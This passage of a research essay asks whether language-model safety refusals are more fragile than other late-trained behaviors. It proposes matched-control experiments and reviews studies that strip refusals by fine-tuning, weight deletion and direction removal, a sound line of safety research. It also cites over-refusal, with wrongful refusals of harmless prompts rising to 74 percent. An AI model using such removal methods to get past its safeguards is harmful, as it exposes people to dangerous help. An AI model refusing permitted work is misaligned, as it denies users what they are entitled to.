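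Refusals also spread to other topics. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse only harmful political requests. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behavior on broader safety tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, but wrongful refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2 to 74 percent. A model trained to refuse cooking questions might likewise become generally reluctant and start refusing harmful requests, so each behavior needs its own copy of the model. The training data should also include normal answers to questions on closely related topics, such as farming. *Safety for Whom?* tested this kind of boundary with 1,539 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

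A rough version of the experiment is possible with existing assistants. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists what the open model Tulu 3 learned to refuse, including incomplete requests and requests that treat it as a person. Some assistants also refuse politically sensitive questions, which *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats as a distinct subset of refusals. Researchers could fine-tune one of these models further and count its safety refusals and its other refusals before and after. This would take few resources, but the developers didn't train the two kinds equally, which could itself explain any difference in how well they last.

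The three other controls also need care, because late behaviors vary widely in how well they last. In *CapTrack*, further training left simple constraints on punctuation and capital letters largely intact, although overall instruction following declined markedly in the Llama models. In *InstructReplay*, training on short answers lowered compliance by 11 points for length constraints, but by at least 55 points for constraints on structure or specific content. The result of an experiment that tested only one format would therefore depend heavily on which format it used. For personas, *Objective Matters* (2026) found that small and medium amounts of harmless fine-tuning mostly kept a Llama assistant's scores on traits such as narcissism within the margin of error. But nobody had trained those traits into the assistant, so the result doesn't show how long a trained persona would last.

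Research on emergent misalignment already uses matched controls of this kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. Training on the controls mostly changed behavior very little, with an average shift of at most 0.090. The exception was one 14-billion-parameter model that shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, which is a good reason to run the control in every model.

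### Measuring what survives

Let $s$ be the share of relevant requests on which a model shows behavior $b$. Its retention after further training on data $d$ is

$$R_b(d)=\frac{s_b^{\text{further}}(d)-s_b^{\text{base}}}{s_b^{\text{post}}-s_b^{\text{base}}}.$$

The safety-specific effect is the gap between the matched control and safety, averaged over a set $D$ of different kinds of further training:

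$$E=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\bigl[R_{\text{control}}(d)-R_{\text{safety}}(d)\bigr].$$

A positive $E$ means safety is more fragile than its control. The set $D$ should include data that reward answering, such as general instructions, and data that don't, such as plain prose with no requests or questions that the model rightly declines. It could also include the model's own answers to harmless questions, which Fraser and colleagues found to erode safety much less than answers written by people.

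All the numbers in this example are invented. They show the percentage of requests each model refuses, with retention in brackets.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Cooking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 10 |
| After post-training | 90 | 90 |
| Then general instructions | 48 (30%) | 42 (40%) |
| Then school mathematics | 75 (75%) | 74 (80%) |
| Then plain prose | 84 (90%) | 82 (90%) |

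The gaps are 10, 5 and 0 points, so $E$ is 5 points. After the general instructions, the model refuses harmful requests more often than cooking questions (48 percent compared with 42 percent), but the harmful refusals have lower retention because the base model already refused more of the harmful requests. Harmful refusals lost 70 percent and cooking refusals lost 60 percent, so at most a seventh of the loss in harmful refusals is related to safety.

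Even that seventh may not be real. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train models to ignore misleading hints, such as "I believe the answer is B", and then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost 19 to 45 percent of their improvement. However, the same fine-tuning also made the original Gemma more susceptible to hints. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this effect, the remaining loss was within random variation of zero for every method.

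To make the same correction here, the base model has to go through each kind of further training too:

$$R_b^{*}(d)=\frac{s_b^{\text{further}}(d)-s_b^{\text{base+further}}(d)}{s_b^{\text{post}}-s_b^{\text{base}}}.$$

Suppose general instructions alone lower the base model's refusals of harmful requests from 30 to 24 percent and leave its refusals of cooking questions at 10 percent. Corrected retention is then 40 percent for both harmful requests, (48 − 24) / 60, and cooking questions, (42 − 10) / 80, so there is no longer a gap between them.

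Two published studies have measured a safety behavior and another behavior in similar ways. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five assistants either to remove refusals or to make answers shorter, and then fine-tuned them. After supervised fine-tuning, on average 31 percent of the effect on refusals and 73 percent of the effect on answer length remained. After reinforcement learning on other data, nearly all of both effects remained.

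In Glass and colleagues' experiment, the absence of refusals was fragile. The average refusal rate rose from 6 to 61 percent, even though only about 0.1 percent of the supervised examples were refusals. They conclude that the loss depends on how strongly the training opposes the edited behavior, which fits the opposition account. They also warn against directly comparing the percentages for refusals and answer length, because a refusal rate must stay between 0 and 100 percent but an answer can always get longer. Comparing only refusal rates avoids this problem.

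The other study, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), is evidence against the safety-specific account. Plaut trained four models that use simulated tools, first on safety and then on helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. In this setting, being safe might mean checking a patient's records before changing a dose. The baseline was a model trained only on the second goal. The models kept 84 percent of their safety gain on average after helpfulness training, but only 4 to 11 percent of their helpfulness gain after safety training.

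But the two behaviors were poorly matched. The assistants started out fairly helpful and not very safe, so safety training could move them much further than helpfulness training could. A model that refuses everything also gets the top safety score and the lowest helpfulness score, so training for one goal works against the other. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Even so, the result shows that safety behavior learned in post-training doesn't always disappear in the next round of training.

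Measuring how quickly each behavior returns would take little extra work. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. If 10 examples of refusing cooking requests restored the cooking behavior just as well, quick recovery would be an ordinary property of lightly trained behaviors.

### The same search for every behavior

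The claim that safety depends on few weights needs its own control. The experimenters would run the search by Wei and colleagues on each of the five models, with that model's behavior in place of refusals, and record the smallest edit that removes it:

$$k_b=\min\{k:\;R_b(k)\le 0.2\;\text{ and }\;U(k)\ge U_0-u\}.$$

Here $k$ is the share of weights deleted, $R_b(k)$ is the retention after the deletion, $U$ is the model's score on other abilities, $U_0$ is that score before the edit, and $u$ is the largest loss allowed. The cutoff of 0.2 is arbitrary but has to be the same for every behavior. If $k$ were near 3 percent for both harmful requests and cooking questions, the well-known figure would not be specific to safety.

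Each behavior also has to get the same number of removal attempts, because one that gets a hundred will seem easier to remove than one that gets five. Each edit needs to be compared with one that deletes the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers, because deleting weights from some layers may do more damage whichever weights are chosen. The ability score should include post-trained habits, such as clear formatting, as well as skills from pretraining.

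*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this kind of measurement. It reports how much accuracy on harmless tasks a model loses before attacks succeed more than 85 percent of the time. Models with the paper's own safety training lost about 19 percent and were substantially more robust than their ordinary counterparts. But the paper compares only refusals trained in different ways, not refusals with other behaviors.

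The closest published study is by Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, who ran one search on refusals and seven other behaviors. For refusals, they start with a score gap: the average score the model gives to typical first words of a refusal, minus the average for first words of a compliant answer. They then run each prompt twice, once normally and once slightly altered (a misspelled "methamphetamine", for example), and score each MLP unit by

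$$I_n=c_n\,\Delta a_n,$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the unit's activity and $c_n$ is how strongly the unit pushes the gap up or down. For the other behaviors they change only the alteration and the two sets of first words. Then they delete the 50 highest-scoring units out of about 350,000 in Qwen3-4B.

| Behavior | Change in its score gap |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −64% |
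| Not agreeing with a false premise | −80% |
| Choosing English or Chinese | 0% |
| Recalling facts | 0% |
| Writing out reasoning | 0% |
| Detecting mathematics | 0% |
| Calling tools | 0% |
| Writing code | 0% |

Deleting 50 random units from the same layers changed the refusal gap by only 0.2 percent. Refusal is not unique in depending on a few units, since resistance to false premises depended even more on its 50. Post-training also shapes tool calling and written reasoning, but these are not concentrated in this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a behavior concentrates in a few units when post-training works against a tendency from pretraining, such as complying or agreeing. This differs from the opposition account, which is about data that come after post-training.

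The paper's explanation is plausible, but it rests on two positive cases out of eight. The paper is also inconsistent about whether tool calling opposes pretraining, since the main table says it does not and the text says it does. The search covers only MLP units, so a zero may mean the behavior depends on a few attention components instead. The result also doesn't hold in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the units had no effect on refusals but did affect agreement with false premises.

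It is also unclear how much the deletion reduced refusals. The deletion changed the form of the response for 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning about the harm, but the model complied with only three. On a smaller set of prompts, 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance, but Liu and colleagues judged each answer by its first 60 tokens. The score gap may reflect how a response opens more than whether the model helps.

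Two other studies also reused a search. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 separately on seven sets of preferences and ranked its units by how much their activity changed. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar. Its training is closer to the matched design, but the study compares rankings rather than the smallest edit that removes each behavior. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) applied the set-difference method to reasoning in two models trained to reason. Deleting the located weights made the models safer, while deleting random weights did not. So the method does find something when applied to another post-trained ability, but the study aimed to recover safety, not to compare how easily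 each ability could be removed.

### What each account predicts

| Comparison | Safety-specific | General | Response-form | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and topic-swapped refusals | Harmful refusals go first | About equal | About equal | About equal if the new data are equally far from both topics |
| Harmful refusals and format on a cue | Refusals go first | About equal | Refusals go first | Refusals go first after ordinary answers, format after terse ones |
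| Harmful refusals and persona | Refusals go first | About equal | Refusals go first | Persona goes first only if the new answers clash with it more |
| Harmful refusals and new skill | Refusals go first | About equal | Refusals go first | Refusals go first unless the new data contradict the skill |
| Further training that stops rewarding answers | Harmful refusals still go before swapped ones | Little change | Little change | Both kinds of refusal last much longer |
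| Smallest edit that removes the behavior | Smallest for harmful refusals | Similar for all | Similar for both refusals, larger for the rest | No prediction |

Only the top row separates the safety-specific account from all the others. If harmful refusals and cooking refusals faded together, that would be strong evidence against the safety-specific account, but the other three would remain possible. The comparisons with a format, a persona and a skill could then distinguish the general account from the response-form account. To test the opposition account, experimenters would have to change the later data and keep the behaviors the same.

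More than one account could be partly right. Harmful refusals might disappear slightly before cooking refusals, and both might disappear long before the persona. The sizes of those gaps would then matter more than choosing a single account. Harmful refusals might also outlast cooking refusals, which none of the accounts in the table clearly predicts. This could happen because base models already refuse some harmful requests, so post-training would be strengthening an existing tendency.

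The design keeps all the training late, so it can't show whether the timing matters. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models with and without safety data in pretraining. After safety instruction tuning, attack success was low in all of them. After further training on school mathematics, it rose only marginally in the models that had safety data in pretraining, and much more in the others. But the more durable models had also been trained on more safety data in total. A matched experiment would move the same examples from late to early training, both for refusals of harmful requests and for refusals of cooking requests.

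### How the comparison could mislead

Ceiling effects can hide differences, since two models that refuse every request in a test may differ greatly in how close they are to answering. Training both behaviors to about 90 percent leaves room to see a difference, and a graded measure such as the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, helps further by stretching the scale near 0 and 100 percent. In the invented example, switching to log-odds changes retention after general instructions to 25 percent for harmful requests and 43 percent for cooking questions, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 17. A difference that appears on only one scale is weak evidence, because the choice of scale can even change which method has the larger relapse. In the Llama models of Gupta and colleagues, one method had the largest relapse on the ordinary scale, but another had a larger one in log-odds.

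**Judges.** Most safety tests use a threshold to classify answers as harmful or not, and judges also differ in what they measure. Zhang and colleagues scored a Llama base model and a version trained on fixed refusals in several ways. Training lowered the unsafe share from 92.5 to 44.6 percent as scored by Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. But the StrongREJECT score, where lower is also better, worsened slightly, from 0.261 to 0.290. This is probably because StrongREJECT measures how useful a harmful answer is, and a base model's answers are often not much use. With StrongREJECT, the denominator of the retention formula is therefore negative, and retention can't be meaningfully calculated.

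Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests already, and a judge may also count their failures to answer as safe. A better baseline might be a sixth copy, trained on the general instructions but on none of the five behaviors. It would answer questions properly, so comparing the other copies with it would show what the behavior training added. The experimenters could also look for harmless requests that base models sometimes decline, so that both kinds of refusal start from a similar level.

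Behaviors should start out equally strong before their retention is compared. Retention is an unstable measure when post-training added little, as it did for most of the science and news controls that Guo and colleagues used. Equal scores don't guarantee equal strength, as Sheikh found with mathematics models. Two sets of refusals should therefore match in wording, repetition and log-odds, as well as in the final refusal rate.

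**Too few seeds.** Guo and colleagues averaged over two random seeds. That is enough to establish a collapse of 60 points but not a gap of 5. Suppose retention varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma=8$ points. With $n$ independent runs for each behavior, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

For a gap of 5 points to be twice its standard error, $n$ has to be about 20, or seven runs for each of three kinds of further training. The runs should also repeat the post-training, because chance can affect how durable a behavior is when the model first learns it. Test prompts and judges also add variation, which Plaut handled by resampling tasks, evaluators and seeds together.

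With five behaviors, several kinds of data and two scales, some gap will probably look large by chance, so the experimenters should write down their predictions beforehand. Gupta and colleagues did this in their study of misleading hints, and 14 of their 27 scored predictions were correct.

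## What general fragility would mean for claims about alignment

Suppose researchers ran the matched experiment and found that refusals of harmful requests fade no faster than refusals of cooking questions, tables or personas. The general account would then be right. People draw three different conclusions from the fragility of refusals, and the result would affect each of them differently:

- "This model's developers aligned it poorly" would lose most of its support.
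- "Models can lose their safeguards in practice" would be as true as before.
- "Capability is more durable than alignment" would turn into a claim about stages of training.

### Evidence that both hypotheses predict

How far a finding should change a belief depends on how much more probable the finding is if the belief is true than if it is false. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that a certain model is poorly aligned, and $E$ the finding that it loses its refusals after brief, harmless fine-tuning. Bayes' rule, written with odds, is

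$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(\text{not }W\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid \text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the finding should barely change anyone's mind. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume a 30 percent prior probability that the model is poorly aligned.

| View of fragility | $P(E\mid W)$ | $P(E\mid\text{not }W)$ | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
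|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned models usually keep their refusals | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 67% |
| Undecided, with even odds on the other two views | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.73 | 43% |
| General account: nearly all models lose them | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |

The middle row is probably closest to a reasonable position today, since no experiment has settled which account is right. If so, the collapse of refusals is some evidence of poor alignment, but much less than it seems to someone who hasn't considered the general account.

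Differences between models can still be informative. For example, training on school mathematics weakened refusals in only one of the seven assistants that Cao and colleagues tested. If one model loses its refusals under a treatment that nearly all others withstand, the likelihood ratio for that model may be well above 1. But something about its post-training as a whole might be the cause, so the comparison would still need a control behavior.

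### Equal fragility may not be good enough

Given the collapses that Guo and colleagues measured, a company that fine-tunes an assistant has to test its refusals again, whether or not other trained habits, such as using bullet points, are just as fragile.

Safety may also need to be more durable than formatting. A missing table is only a nuisance, and hardly anyone tries to cause one, but some people work hard to get past refusals. Suppose a base model refuses 30 percent of harmful requests, post-training raises this to 99.9 percent, and further fine-tuning lowers it to 99 percent. The model has kept almost 99 percent of what post-training added, which would be excellent for a format, but it now answers ten times as many harmful requests. Someone who is refused can also ask again.

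*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, sets a standard of this kind. It says that a fundamental goal for safe deployment is for aligned behavior to persist under adversarial pressure. Safety behavior can fail this standard even if it is as durable as the model's other behavior. This reply seems right, but it shows only that current safeguards may be inadequate. The original claim was that safety behavior is weaker than other behavior learned late in training.

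Results from Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that developers can make aligned behavior more durable. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on a mixture that included conversations rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. On two health tests, which the fine-tuning targeted directly, the model's scores fell by 0.31 and 0.21, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. On three broader tests of alignment, its scores fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so, as they point out, a large amount of reinforcement learning might have the same effect whatever it rewards, which would fit well with the view that fragility comes from post-training in general.

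### Refusals and aims

A model's loss of refusals doesn't show what it aims at, meaning the outcomes it tends to bring about when it has a choice. A model that no longer refuses to explain lock-picking may be as honest and as willing to let people correct it as before.

Some evidence supports this separation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the direction behind refusals from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant. Its refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25 percent to zero, but its moral judgment score barely changed (0.75 before the edit and 0.73 after).

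The two also seem to come from different stages of training. The directions that represent moral content reached their final form in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning then rotated them once by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, about twice what a matched random comparison gives. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal direction, at least in this model. This is in some tension with the earlier suggestion that post-training mainly amplifies refusal mechanisms from pretraining.

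However, a model with bad aims could also know right from wrong. Soares says in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a model's skill at answering moral questions is "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment. This is the same likelihood-ratio argument, applied to a reassuring finding instead of a worrying one.

Removing refusals can also change unrelated behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two assistants with edited versions that rarely refused, using 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, but the edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Optimism about shares is not an aim, and Fafuła didn't test whether an unrelated edit of similar size might have had the same effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume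 that removing refusals leaves a model's other behavior unchanged.

Refusals that survived any amount of further training would not show that a model had good aims either.

### From capability to stages of training

Under the general account, alignment is more fragile than capability because models learn it later in training, so abilities that a model acquires late should often be fragile too.

Further training can also weaken some other abilities learned in post-training. Sheikh's drilled model lost much of its trained reasoning after unrelated instruction tuning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can overwrite abilities acquired earlier in the same training, and that replaying past successes reduces the loss. Yuan, Chen and colleagues describe a similar loss when supervised fine-tuning follows reinforcement learning in *Mitigating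 Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025). They suspect that supervised fine-tuning overwrites the earlier gains because it changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does.

They also found that updates from reinforcement learning have less to spare. Discarding a random half of such an update lowered the average score on six reasoning tests from 35.5 to 29.9 percent, while doing the same to a supervised update lowered it only from 29.3 to 28.4. (They did not enlarge the remaining changes to compensate, as DARE does, so the test also halves the average size of the update.)

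Late gains in reasoning can be as easy to produce as refusals. Tiny adapters can produce some of these gains, and Akgül and colleagues matched the results of full reinforcement learning with a simpler method that needs only tens of problems and a few minutes on one graphics processor. The contrast between capability and alignment may therefore narrow as developers get more of their models' capability from late training. How far it narrows is uncertain, because a gain that is easy to add may still last, as it did in Sheikh's once-trained model.

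Capability could also be more durable than safety behavior in practice, even if both were equally fragile in the weights. People who fine-tune a model for accounting will notice if it can no longer add and will change the training until it can, but they may never notice that it has stopped refusing to help with fraud.

### Does capability training set a model's alignment?

One hypothesis is that a model's alignment will mostly depend on whichever parts of training gave it its capabilities. In long tasks, a model presumably relies on habits it formed while learning to do them. Separate training in good behavior may only teach it what to say in situations like those it was trained on. On this view, making refusals harder to remove would not improve alignment much, because other parts of training shape the model's aims.

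There are good objections to this. Coding exercises never put human control at stake, so even perfect rewards for coding would do little to shape how a model treats it. The training that most resembles a model's eventual use might matter more than the training that made it capable. It is also unclear which stage of training the hypothesis refers to, since pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge but reinforcement learning may supply more of its ability to pursue long tasks.

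The experimental results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes models that were trained on 230,000 extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, then given ordinary training in reasoning. The documents made a clear difference on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of document did not differ consistently in their effects, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. Although the models had no safety training, their scores on all but one of the conversational alignment tests rose during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. This fits the hypothesis and is another sign that alignment scores can change independently of refusal training.

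Other results count against a strong version. When Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, the model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 alignment tests. The two models had nearly the same capability training, so that training alone can't have determined their alignment. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations didn't significantly improve results on the ten tests they checked. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand.

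### Soares's claim about generalization

The idea that alignment falls behind capability predates most of these experiments and wasn't originally about fine-tuning. Soares argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well in domains far outside its training, and that its good behavior will not carry over to them, even if nobody has overwritten that behavior.

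His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so many parts of training push a system toward competence. Nothing comparable pushes it toward the aims its developers want, because a competent system can pursue almost any aim. His main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a desire for sex rather than for reproduction as such. Once people were clever enough, they invented condoms.

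*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that a model can find factual errors more easily than errors in its values. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. Its code will fail or its results will contradict each other, so it can find and correct the mistake. If it has instead learned to make people dependent on it, it gets no comparable evidence of a mistake, and whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

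Experiments on further fine-tuning don't test either argument. Two behaviors can be equally easy to overwrite but differ in how well they generalize to new situations, so the general account and Soares's claim could both be true. His claim is disputed. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. The last step of the fragility argument, that alignment may fall behind capability, may be correct, but the ease of removing refusals is weak evidence for it.

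### Sparsity as a measure of brittleness

Wei and colleagues propose using the sparsity of the weights behind safety, alongside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to measure how brittle a model's alignment is. If most behaviors learned late in training depend on few weights, then finding that a single model's safety does too is only weak evidence about its safety training. Comparing models might be more informative.

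Raw figures are hard to compare, though. The deletion that removed most refusals took a smaller share of the weights in the larger Llama 2 than in the smaller one, which makes the larger model look more brittle. But it took more weights in total, roughly 220 million compared with 170 million, which suggests the opposite.

This table gives invented numbers for the smallest share of weights whose deletion removes each behavior. Subtracting the figure for a control behavior in the same model would help, because the model's size and the search method affect both figures.

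| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cooking questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| B | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| C | 8% | 14% | 6 points |

Models A and B have the same raw figure, but B is the only one of the two in which safety behavior depends on fewer weights than a comparable behavior does. That would be a reason to look for something unusual in B's safety training. The difference between the two behaviors is the same in B and C, yet refusals are harder to delete from C. The raw figure therefore matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since anyone who has the weights can edit them.

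It isn't known whether either figure predicts how well refusals survive further fine-tuning. The freezing experiment is a reason for doubt, because fine-tuning removed refusals even when it could not change the weights they depended on. Researchers would have to measure sparsity and retention in many more models than the two Wei and colleagues studied. The measure might also stop working once developers trained for it, because they could raise the figure by spreading refusals over more weights without making the refusals last longer under further training.
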